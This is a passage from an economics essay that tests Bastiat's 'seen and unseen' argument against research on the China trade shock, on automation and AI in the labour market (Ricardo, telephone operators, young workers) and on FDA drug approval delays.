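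Wages fell outside manufacturing but not detectably within it. Factories may have kept their best-paid workers, which would hold up the average. Shops and other local businesses lost customers while more people were looking for jobs. A hairdresser in a furniture town does not compete with Chinese firms, but she loses income when her customers lose theirs. Like Bastiat's shoemaker, she bears a loss that is easy to overlook, and a study of furniture workers alone would have missed it.

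### The places recovered, the workers less so

Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that in 2019 the more exposed areas still had less manufacturing employment, lower employment rates and lower income per person.

These studies compared an area's residents in different years, who might not have been the same people. The 2025 study used employers' records from 43 states to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. Its estimates are for an area whose exposure was one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above average.

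| Effect on a more exposed area | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, as % of adults in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, as % of adults in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, as % of adults in 2000 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate, in percentage points | −1.4 | about −1.0 |

By 2019 the exposed areas had more than replaced the lost jobs, yet a smaller share of their residents seemed to be working. This can happen when the population grows faster than employment. A town that goes from 100 adults with 70 jobs to 105 adults with 72 jobs gains two jobs, but its employment rate falls from 70% to 68.6%. The estimated reduction in the employment rate is less certain for 2019 than for 2010, because it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

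Most of the new jobs went to people who were not working in 2000. Some were immigrants taking their first American job, and others, many of them US-born Hispanics, were children in 2000. Women and college graduates also gained a large share. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and many of the rest were in shops and restaurants. About 62% of the net gain was in jobs that paid no more than the bottom third of American workers had earned in 2000.

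Most people who worked in factories in 2000 stayed where they were, and those in exposed areas were less likely than other factory workers to take a job in another area. Autor and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as family ties, cheaper housing in a depressed town and a lack of jobs in the places workers might have moved to, but they cannot tell from their data which mattered most. By 2010 the employment rate of workers in exposed areas was about one percentage point lower than that of similar workers elsewhere. Most of this gap had closed by 2019, but their earnings never fully recovered. Those who had started with low or middling pay became much less likely to reach the top third of earners, and for the middling group this was true even of those who stayed in local manufacturing.

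More than half of the fall in factory jobs by 2019 came from fewer young people (those under 18 in 2000) entering manufacturing, rather than from workers leaving it. No particular person could point to a job he had lost this way, and the same was true of the jobs that American manufacturers never offered after the 2018 tariffs.

### Why the towns do not add up to a country

It is tempting to multiply the effect of $1,000 by the country's average exposure and call the result the national loss. To see what this leaves out, take a simplified version of the regression in the 2013 study:

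ΔLᵢ = γ + β xᵢ + eᵢ

ΔLᵢ is the change in the share of adults in area *i* who have jobs, xᵢ is the area's exposure, β is the effect of exposure, and eᵢ is everything else specific to the area. The constant, γ, is the change common to all areas.

Now suppose that trade with China affects every area in two ways. It does local harm of β xᵢ, and it also has an effect *g* that is the same everywhere, perhaps because cheaper goods leave people with more to spend. Let *a* be the change that all areas would have had without the trade. Then:

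ΔLᵢ = (a + g) + β xᵢ + eᵢ

The regression estimates *a* + *g* as a single number. We cannot tell from it how much is *g*, because the common effect reached every area. When we subtract one area's outcome from another's, *g* cancels. But the national effect of the trade is *g* + β x̄, where x̄ is average exposure, and this effect could be positive or negative.

In a hypothetical example, two towns each have 100,000 adults. Imports rise by $3,000 per worker in the furniture town and by $1,000 in the office town. Over the decade, the furniture town loses 1,000 jobs and the office town gains 500. The gap is 1,500 jobs, or 1.5% of adults, for a $2,000 difference in exposure, so β is −0.75 percentage points per $1,000, close to the actual estimate for all jobs.

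| | Furniture town | Office town | Both towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed change in jobs | −1,000 | +500 | −500 |
| **If both would have grown without the trade** | | | |
| Change without the trade | +1,250 | +1,250 | +2,500 |
| Effect of the trade | −2,250 | −750 | −3,000 |
| **If both would have shrunk without the trade** | | | |
| Change without the trade | −750 | −750 | −1,500 |
| Effect of the trade | −250 | +1,250 | +1,000 |

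The data and the estimate of β are the same in both cases. In the first, *g* is zero and the trade eliminates 3,000 jobs across the two towns. In the second, *g* is 2,000 jobs per town and the trade creates 1,000 jobs on balance. Data from more towns would make the estimate of β more precise but would not help us choose between the cases.

Towns also affect one another. If the furniture town's residents cancel their insurance policies with a firm in the office town, that town becomes a poor guide to what would have happened without the trade. Ugolini and Verma (2025), in *An Econometric Framework for General Equilibrium Analysis of Trade Shocks*, try to account for such links by measuring how the shock changes each region's access to customers elsewhere.

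Autor, Dorn and Hanson turned their local estimate into a national figure. They calculated that Chinese competition removed 1.53 million American manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007 and accounted for about a fifth of the fall in the share of working-age adults employed in manufacturing. As they stated, this assumes that exposure to Chinese imports lowers the total number of manufacturing jobs rather than just moving jobs between areas. They thought this plausible because the United States was importing far more from China than it exported there. In a footnote they acknowledged that their method would not measure any effect on national employment and wages.

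Many readers overlooked the assumption. *You Autor Know*, from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that populists have used the research to claim that trade with China reduced American employment overall, although the papers mainly compare some areas with others. It blames this partly on "questionable claims" in the papers. The complaint is right about the national total, but it does not undermine the comparison between places. Bertrand (2021), commenting on the persistence study, made a similar distinction between the national decline of manufacturing and the lasting harm to the most exposed communities.

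### Looking for the missing part

A general equilibrium model can estimate a national total because it simulates the economy with and without China's growth. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019), in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, modelled more than a thousand American labour markets, each a combination of a state and an industry. Workers in the model can change jobs or move but face barriers to doing either, and industries buy from one another. In the model, Chinese competition eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs, or 16% of the decline in manufacturing employment from 2000 to 2007, but the country as a whole gained.

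The 2013 study's figure for the same years was 982,000. One figure comes from scaling up a local comparison and the other from a simulation, so they are not direct rivals, but they still differ on the same question about manufacturing. The model's estimate has also changed. An earlier version, *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2015), reported a loss of about a million jobs. It put the gain in American welfare at 0.2% in the short run and 6.7% in the long run, so nearly all of the benefit came late in that version too.

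The 2019 model conflicts more sharply with the local evidence on migration. In the model, moving between places is an important way for workers to adjust in the long run, but Autor and colleagues found that workers in exposed areas became less mobile. The persistence study also found that incomes in different areas diverged much more than standard trade models predict. If a model assumes that leaving a declining town is easier than it is, it will understate what people there lose and perhaps overstate the national gain.

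Wang, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examining the Effects of Trading with China on Local Labor Markets*, included American firms that buy Chinese parts and materials. These firms are in the opposite position to the tractor maker who pays more because of a steel tariff. With them included, the study found that trade with China raised local employment and real wages, mostly through more jobs outside manufacturing. This directly contradicts the 2013 study, since both compare American regions.

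The 2013 study made a rougher adjustment, subtracting imported inputs from its measure of exposure. This reduced the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs by 18%. The 2025 study also cites American and Australian research that found roughly no change in employment in industries that buy from sectors facing Chinese competition. So the benefit to firms that use Chinese inputs is plausible, but its size is disputed.

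The national figures drawn from this work need particular caution. Stanford SCCEI's *The Implications of Trade with China on U.S. Labor and Wages*, a research centre's summary, reports a net employment gain of 1.27% a year and higher real wages for 75% of workers. Roughly 125 million working-age Americans had jobs in 2000, so that gain would mean about 1.6 million extra jobs every year, more than the 2013 study's estimate of manufacturing losses over seventeen years. A comparison of regions cannot establish such a total because of the same problem with the constant.

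In *What are the Price Effects of Trade?*, Jaravel and Sager (2019) used the detailed price records behind the official American price indices to compare products that faced more Chinese competition with products that faced less. They found that when China's share of the market for a product rose by one percentage point, the product's consumer price fell by 1.91%. Much of the fall came from American-made goods, whose producers cut their profit margins to compete. Prices fell most for the kinds of products that people without college degrees buy.

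Jaravel and Sager calculate that consumers gained about $411,000 for each job displaced, roughly ten times a worker's annual earnings. They estimate that by 2007 the cheaper goods were worth about $1,500 a year to the average household. These gains are consistent with the local job losses, since people who lost their jobs could also benefit from lower prices.

But consumers gained more than the country did. Where American firms gave up profit, buyers gained at the expense of the firms' owners, as Bonhomme would if the French mine owner had to cut his price. The $1,500 estimate also rests on the assumption that trade with China did not move all prices together, which neither a comparison of products nor a comparison of towns can check.

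The persistence study found that average real income appears to have fallen in a substantial fraction of areas, even with generous estimates of how much consumers gained from cheaper goods.

### Did the freed workers find other work?

Bastiat's claim that freed labour finds other work can mean that the country ends up with as much work as before, or that the people who lost their jobs find equally good ones. His accounting of gains and losses supports only the first meaning, and the China studies show why the difference matters.

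For the country as a whole, the evidence is mostly indirect but fairly favourable to Bastiat. Caliendo and colleagues found a national gain, and Hanson said in an interview that nothing in the persistence study "challenges the idea that free trade raises gross domestic product". Even the exposed areas eventually had more jobs than they would have had with average exposure.

In Bastiat's example, Bonhomme pays for Belgian iron with millinery, so the milliner gains an order when the mine owner loses one. American trade with China was less balanced. Annual US imports from China grew by $304 billion between 1991 and 2007, while annual exports to China grew by only $47 billion between 1992 and 2007. China lent or invested much of the difference abroad. That money could still pay for work in the United States, but American exporters did not gain orders as quickly as other manufacturers lost them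 to imports. In the 2013 study's model, manufacturing and other industries that trade across regions can shrink when trade is unbalanced, but need not when it is balanced.

For the people displaced, his claim holds only in a weak sense. Many of them did find work, but their employment rate took more than a decade to come close to that of similar workers elsewhere, and their earnings did not catch up. Local factory workers who moved into other local jobs account for less than 15% of the fall in manufacturing employment and less than 6% of the growth in other jobs. When a fifty-year-old loses a job in a furniture factory and a twenty-five-year-old later gets one in a hospital, the total number of jobs is unchanged. That answers the fifty-year-old only if we assume that gains and losses can be added across people, and the same would be true if a machine had replaced him.

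### Compensation

If the country gains overall, the winners could in principle pay the losers and still come out ahead. Jaravel and Sager think this is possible because they estimate a large gain to consumers. Standard trade models predict much smaller price effects, which would make the gain only about $40,000 per displaced job, close to a year's earnings, and leave far less money to pay the losers. Taxes also discourage work and other useful activity, and the 2013 study uses a typical estimate that this wastes 40 cents for every dollar raised.

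In practice the losers received little. For each $1,000 of extra imports per worker, government payments rose by about $58 per resident, or $113 per worker, while household wage income fell by $549 per working-age adult. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal programme for people who lose their jobs to imports, provided 23 cents of the $58. Disability insurance, which Congress did not design for this purpose, provided more than thirty times as much, and most of its recipients stay on it until they retire or die.

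Hanson has suggested more generous unemployment insurance, larger tax credits for low earners and locally designed training in areas hurt by trade. The 2025 results are a reason to be cautious about judging such help by the number of jobs in a town. A subsidy that attracts a new employer may mostly benefit people who arrive later or were still at school when the factory closed. By 2019 such a subsidy could have looked successful in the employment figures even if it had done nothing for the factory workers. Payments or training tied to displaced workers would reach them more reliably, provided they used the help.

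The harm from Chinese imports also does not imply that later tariffs would undo it. A worker who was fifty in 2000 was sixty-eight when the 2018 tariffs began, and by then his town depended on other employers. Autor and colleagues conclude from recent research that tariffs appear ineffective against joblessness concentrated in particular regions.

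## Machines, telephone operators and AI: what happens to displaced workers

Bastiat thought that machines and imports displace workers in the same way. In his chapter on machines, he wrote that people like a bargain, whether it comes from a foreign producer or a machine. In both cases they get the same product for less labour, and the displaced workers are free to do something else. He called governments inconsistent for banning foreign goods while only complaining about machines.

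### The saved franc

In Bastiat's example, Jacques Bonhomme pays two workers a franc each. He then devises an arrangement of ropes and weights that halves the work, so he dismisses one of the men and keeps a franc. Everyone notices the dismissed worker, but few people notice that Bonhomme will spend or lend the franc he saved, and that it will pay somebody to do new work.

| | Before the machine | After the machine |
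|---|---|---|
| Wages for the original work | 2 francs | 1 franc |
| Wages for new work | nothing | 1 franc |
| Total wages | 2 francs | 2 francs |
| What the country gets | the original product | the original product and something new |

Bastiat expects readers to object that the employer, Bonhomme, keeps the whole gain. He agrees that Bonhomme does at first, but competition soon forces him to lower his price by a franc, which his customers can then spend on something else.

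Bastiat rejected as unscientific the argument, made by other defenders of machines, that a cheaper product sells so well that its makers need as many workers as before. He objected that this implies a machine does harm whenever sales fail to grow. He imagines a country where every man already wears a hat. If a machine halves the price of hats, the men may not buy more, and the hatmakers will dismiss workers. But every customer has money left over, and spending it pays wages in other trades. Bastiat had seen a newspaper subscription fall from 80 francs to 48, and he supposed that readers would spend the 32 francs on food, clothes and furniture as well as on more newspapers. He concluded, in Econlib's translation, that "never, never are economies effected at the expense of jobs and wages".

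The hat example matters because people still rely on the argument that Bastiat rejected. A 2026 article from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, applies Bastiat's reasoning to AI but also cites Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines. England had 7,900 people making cotton textiles in 1760 and 320,000 in 1787, because cloth became so much cheaper that people bought far more of it. Cotton was a fortunate case, and Bastiat wanted an argument that would also cover goods like hats, whose sales might not rise when they become cheaper.

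### Ricardo changes his mind

The English economist David Ricardo once held much the same view. He believed that when a machine displaced workers, the money that had paid their wages still existed, and its owner would use it to employ them on something else. In 1821, 29 years before Bastiat's pamphlet, he withdrew this opinion in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He gives the example of a man who runs a farm and a workshop with £20,000 of capital. The man has £7,000 in buildings and tools and uses the other £13,000 to pay wages. In a normal year his workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, which replaces the wages and leaves him £2,000 in profit.

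One year an employer has half his men build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of necessities. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the necessities, which leaves only £5,500 for the next year's wages.

| | Normal year | Year of building | Each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | nothing | £7,500 | nothing |
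| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The owner still has £20,000 of capital and earns the same profit, so he has no reason to mind that total production has halved. But he now has less than half as much money to spend on wages. He dismisses workers only after the machine is built.

Bastiat and Ricardo disagree about whether the money that paid the dismissed workers is still available for wages once the machine is running. Bastiat assumes it is. In his example, the ropes and weights cost nothing, so Bonhomme has two francs for wages both before and after the invention. Ricardo assumes the owner has spent the money on the machine.

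Ricardo also disputed the idea that all spending creates the same amount of work. A rich man who spends £10,000 on furniture employs the people who make it. If he spends the same sum on food and clothing for servants, he employs the servants as well as the people who produce the food and clothing. Bastiat thought it made no difference how the employer spent his savings.

Bastiat blamed the fear of machines on "ignorant prejudice", while Ricardo wrote that the workers' opinion was "not founded on prejudice and error". But Ricardo did not want to discourage machines. He said that his example exaggerated by making the change sudden, whereas in practice machines spread gradually and mostly affect what owners do with new savings. Cheaper goods also let owners save more, and he expected their extra investment to restore the demand for labour before long. If a country discouraged machines, owners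 would take their capital abroad, and it would employ nobody at home.

His example has weaknesses, since it requires a machine so poor that total production halves, and modern employers can borrow to pay wages instead of drawing on last year's harvest. But one possible case is enough to refute "never, never". Whether a particular machine harms workers depends on how much it adds to production and what else people can do, and Bastiat's ledger does not establish either.

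### Old tasks and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the account that most researchers now use. They treat production as a long list of tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. A new machine can then affect the demand for workers in three ways:

- Displacement: the machine takes over tasks that people used to do.
- Productivity: production becomes cheaper, so people can buy more of everything, including things that still take human work.
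- New tasks: firms find new uses for people.

In the simplest version of their model, every task receives an equal share of total spending, so that

total wages = *s* × *Y*

where *s* is the share of tasks that people do and *Y* is the value of everything the economy produces. A machine lowers *s* and raises *Y*. Total wages fall if *s* falls by a larger proportion than *Y* rises.

Suppose people do 60% of tasks and earn the same share of output. If output is 100, wages are 60. A machine then takes over a tenth of their tasks, leaving them with 54% of all tasks. Output has to rise by about 11% to keep wages at 60.

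| | Share of tasks done by people | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| Machine slightly cheaper than workers | 54% | 103 | 55.6 |
| Machine much cheaper than workers | 54% | 120 | 64.8 |
| Machine slightly cheaper, but new tasks appear | 59% | 103 | 60.8 |

The worst machines for workers are therefore those that are barely cheaper than the people they replace. They take away as much work as much cheaper machines would, but hardly lower prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so" technologies.

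In Bastiat's example, the dismissed worker goes on to "some new work". Bastiat does not explain where this work comes from, and nothing guarantees that it will appear, although it often has. The economist David Autor and three co-authors estimated in 2024 that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Some of these titles may be more precise names for old work, and the estimate does not show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

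### The telephone operators

To find out what happens to displaced workers, researchers need a machine that replaced one clearly defined job in some places and not in others. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied one such machine, the mechanical switch in the American telephone system, in *Answering the Call of Automation*. In 1920, AT&T was the country's largest employer, and telephone operator was among the most common jobs for young women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical switching let callers dial the number themselves.

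Between 1920 and 1940, over half of the country's telephone network switched to dialling, usually one city at a time. The company's regional managers chose the dates, and similar cities often switched many years apart. Lawrence, a manufacturing town in Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They then used census records to compare 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not.

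After a switchover, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. This removed nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T hired almost all its operators. Because operators rarely stayed long, the lost jobs might have been a first job for many more women, perhaps 10% to 15% of those in the most affected age groups.

Women who were already operators were hard to trace because many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this by matching census records to family trees on a genealogy website. They compared operators in the cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and both groups with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods. The switchover made operators over 25 about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job ten years later. It also moved operators of all ages who were still working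 into occupations that paid about 5% less. A few, mostly older women, left town.

A government survey at the time followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. After a year, the telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and 33 had found work in other industries, often after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay. The other 27 had neither been rehired nor found work in another industry.

The next generation did better. Young women who reached working age after a switchover were as likely to have jobs as those in cities that still used operators. Among those with jobs, the mix of occupations changed.

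| Occupation | Change in share of working women aged 16 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 percentage points |
| Restaurant work | +0.81 |
| Typist or secretary | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour work | +0.12 |
| Office machine operator | +0.05 |

These shares show where young women worked instead, but not whether enough new jobs replaced the lost ones, because gains and losses in shares always cancel out. A change in the employment rate would show that, and the best estimate is a change of just 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43. That is close to zero, but the data cannot quite rule out that all the operator jobs (0.66% of young women) disappeared without replacement.

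Some of the jobs that replaced telephone operating were worse. Women in their early twenties often became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, while teenagers were more likely to become waitresses. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in wages, but they could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

Dialling did little for productivity, so the recovery cannot have come from cheaper telephone calls. Most of the growth in secretarial work took place in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that local firms found new work for young women once they were available. Displacement seems to have outweighed this new hiring in manufacturing cities, which needed fewer young women, and in places where demand was weak during the Great Depression. As with the broken window, Bastiat's argument is weaker when other resources are already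 idle.

Like the studies of Chinese imports, the comparison of cities leaves out any effect that all cities shared. The change was also slow, as Ricardo expected such changes to be. According to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), an earlier paper by the same economists, mechanical switching dates from the 1880s, and AT&T took nearly a century to automate the operators' work completely.

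### Young workers and AI

AI is spreading much faster, and the best early evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use data from ADP, a payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. They find no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations.

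Employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, not because those already working there left or lost their jobs more often than others. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to do a task for them, and was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, where they use it to help them do the task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge found in textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, than knowledge that comes from practice.

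The 19% is the gap in young people's employment between exposed and less exposed occupations, not an estimate of jobs lost to AI. Suppose each group of occupations employs 100 young people, and five who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The groups now have 95 and 105 workers, a gap of almost 10%, though everybody has a job. Some of this shift may have happened, because total employment in the age group fell by only 2%. That total might have grown without AI, as employment in every older group did, but the payroll data cannot show whether it would have.

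Employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but causes other than AI could explain part of this gap. When the economists compared occupations with similar proportions of college graduates, the gap halved to about 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may therefore be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, comparing occupations with similar levels of education would hide part of its effect.

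Iscenko and Millet (2026) replied to an earlier version of the study, which had reported a 16% relative decline. They accept that young workers in these fields are struggling but call the diagnosis "flawed". Theirs is one of several studies showing that exposed and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge these earlier trends, which were strongest during the pandemic, but answer that the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revised study, they add that their estimates became more sensitive to the choice of method once they adjusted for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

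The gap has kept widening, so the pandemic or interest rates alone are a less likely explanation than they were in 2025. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody has yet measured how much.

The Hoover Institution article gives a more optimistic account of software work, citing more than 67,000 openings for software engineers in April 2026, about twice as many as in mid-2023. Young programmers can still struggle despite these openings if firms want experienced people. The openings also may not all lead to hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that AI can lead employers to post more vacancies that they are less serious about filling.

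### Counting layoffs and missing the rest

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. They also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres had grown by 319,000 jobs more than the normal trend since 2022. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports both figures and warns against comparing them directly. The layoff figure is a total of announced cuts, while the construction figure is an estimate of jobs beyond what the trend would have produced, and those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

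Layoffs are easy to count because each has an employer, a date and a person who had the job. A company that doesn't advertise a post or replace someone who retires has nothing to announce. So the layoff count leaves out slower hiring, the main effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The American tariffs of 2018 had a similar effect on industries that faced higher costs. Goldman's model put the net loss from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026, while the layoffs Goldman counted average about 5,000 a month.

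A count of AI layoffs also leaves out the jobs AI creates. If AI makes accounting cheaper and a bakery spends its savings on another baker, the bakery will not report the new job as an effect of AI, and probably does not know that it is one. Jobs in new occupations are even harder to find because statisticians have no category for them at first. A layoff count therefore cannot show whether AI has raised or lowered total employment.

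Counts of jobs lost to AI also depend on the reasons employers give. Companies blamed AI for 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. In October they blamed it for only 1,265. The drop must reflect the timing of a few large announcements or a shift in how companies explain their decisions, since AI did not become less capable over the summer.

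In *1m+ missing jobs*, an article for the news site Axios, Neil Irwin and Courtenay Brown (2026) suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. Their headline figure is closer to what Bastiat would have wanted than a list of layoffs, but it depends on an assumption about how many jobs there should have been.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since the company's records began in 2009. Because call centres had been growing steadily, the shortfall against the earlier trend is larger than 5.3%. These figures do not prove that AI caused the decline. According to Revelio Labs, call centres had long been a dependable place to start a career in formal office work in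 poorer and middle-income countries, so some of the people affected may be those who never get a first office job.

The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines, a centre of the industry, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, although entry-level opportunities are a problem. This growth can be consistent with the figures above, because outsourcing covers much more than call centres and employment can grow in one country while the world total falls.

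Data-centre construction also looks like the middle column of Ricardo's table. Goldman estimates that companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, said in April that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles". If so, firms are moving money from wages to machines, as Ricardo's farmer did, and builders are earning wages while construction lasts. The comparison is loose, because firms can also pay for data centres with borrowed money or profits. But it is a reason not to treat the 319,000 construction jobs as lasting compensation for the layoffs.

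The layoffs may also come later. Briggs found that companies have usually saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*), and Goldman expects AI to displace more workers after 2027 (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). A recession would be the worst time for these layoffs, because in the telephone study new work appeared most slowly when demand was weak. Young people have had the most trouble getting hired, but among those who lose jobs to AI, workers 35 and over suffer most (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

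### If machines can do the new jobs too

Young women who would have been telephone operators could become typists because automatic exchanges could not type. Bastiat's argument depends on there being work that machines cannot do. The franc Bonhomme saves pays for a second worker only if the next thing he wants takes human labour. If a machine can make that too, the franc goes to the machine's owner, who will spend it, but perhaps on other things that machines make. Bastiat would still be right that the country has more to enjoy, but he would no longer be right that wages are safe.

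In the equation for total wages, new machines would then keep reducing *s*, and no new tasks would raise it again. Total wages could still avoid falling if output grew fast enough. If the share of tasks that people do fell from 60% to 6%, output would have to grow tenfold to keep total wages the same.

Economists often argue that people would have work even if machines were better at everything, because a machine cannot do two jobs at once. Suppose an hour of machine time can produce $100 of legal advice or $20 of gardening. Nobody will use it for gardening while there is legal work left, so human gardeners keep their jobs. This is correct as long as machine time is scarce. But if owners can build more machines until an hour costs $2, and a machine gardens as fast as a person, no gardener can charge more than $2 an hour for the same work, and people might all have jobs that don't pay enough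 to live on.

Ricardo described a similar case with horses instead of machines. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that he could produce more by giving the food of fifty of them to horses. He makes the change, but the men are worse off unless the extra produce is enough to feed them as well as the horses. If it is, Ricardo thought they could find work in manufacturing or as servants.

Some work may stay human because customers want a person to do it. According to the Hoover Institution article, Starbucks has pulled back from automating its coffee shops because customers missed the personal touch. The work of Ricardo's servants is an early example. Nobody knows how much of this work people would pay for if everything else were cheap.

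The article's main argument is historical. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900 and only 3.4% in 1980, yet the labour force had more than tripled and most people had jobs. Anyone who predicted that new jobs would not replace the old ones "would have always been wrong". This is strong evidence about tractors and looms, which could not do the jobs that came next, but weaker evidence about a machine that can learn new jobs as people invent them.

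The article concedes that AI could be the exception, but argues that production would then grow so much that the government could easily afford a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work. The government would still have to collect the money from the owners of the machines. The article opposes starting the payments now because some people would stop working, and everyone else would lose the goods and services they would have produced. This is the kind of unseen loss Bastiat described, and it is large only while employers still have well-paid work for those people.

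## Approving new medicines: harm from bad drugs and harm from delay

The losses in Bastiat's examples are shoes, books and days of farm work. When a government decides which medicines companies may sell, the losses can include lives. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this decision. Patients can die if it approves a drug that harms them or does nothing for them, or if it refuses or delays a drug that would have helped.

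| | FDA approves the drug | FDA refuses or delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Drug is good | Patients get better | Patients stay ill or die, as they would have if nobody had invented it |
| Drug is bad | Patients suffer, and their doctors may report the drug | Nothing happens |

Regulators hear complaints when they approve a bad drug, but not when they delay a good one. A widow whose husband died of heart disease has no reason to blame the delay of a pill she never heard of. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) places such patients in an "invisible graveyard" and argues that overlooking them makes regulators too slow.

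People whom the FDA has protected from a bad drug don't know it, and neither do people who would have benefited from a drug it refused. Both the good and the bad effects of refusing a drug are therefore unseen. To find them, researchers usually have to look at a country that approved the drug.

### Thalidomide in the United States

Around 1960, doctors in many countries gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide for morning sickness. It caused thousands of babies to be born with missing or deformed limbs. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, blocked its sale in the United States because she thought the manufacturer had not tested it adequately, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. If every country had refused the drug, nobody would have known what it did in pregnancy, and Kelsey's decision would have looked like a needless delay to a useful sedative.

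Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, attributes America's escape from widespread thalidomide harm partly to luck. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after sixty days unless the FDA rejected it. Companies could also hand out unapproved drugs for testing with almost no supervision. The maker of thalidomide sent over 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 American doctors. The doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients and did not have to tell them that the drug was experimental. Ten deformed babies were born to American women who took these tablets early in pregnancy.

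Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris amendments. Companies now had to get the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people, obtain the patients' consent, and prove with well-controlled studies that the drug worked, not just that it was safe. The paperwork also grew over these decades. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

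Critics see an irony in this. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who point out that thalidomide worked as a sedative. It was unsafe, and the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs under the 1938 law. They are right that requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped it, but the new rules on testing addressed the way thalidomide had reached American patients.

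Safety and effectiveness are also hard to separate, because the side effects patients should accept depend on what a drug does for them. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that if thalidomide cured leukaemia, it would be on the market. The FDA later approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy and a type of blood cancer, with strict precautions against use in pregnancy.

### Peltzman's missing drugs

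In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first cost-benefit study of the 1962 law. He used the growth in demand for medicines to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law (Mulligan 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*). He estimated that the law had cut the number from 41 a year to 16. American introductions also fell by 54% relative to British ones.

Congress had intended the 1962 law to reduce the number of new drugs by keeping out ineffective ones. Peltzman therefore looked for evidence that doctors had wasted their patients' money on such drugs before the law. If exaggerated advertising had misled doctors, they would have prescribed a new drug often at first and less once they learned how well it worked. He compared demand soon after a drug's introduction with demand four years later and found little difference, either before or after the law. He concluded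 that there had been little waste for the law to prevent.

| Effect of the 1962 law on consumers | Peltzman's estimate, per year |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | +$100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | −$300 to −$400 million |
| Less competition among drugs | −$50 million |
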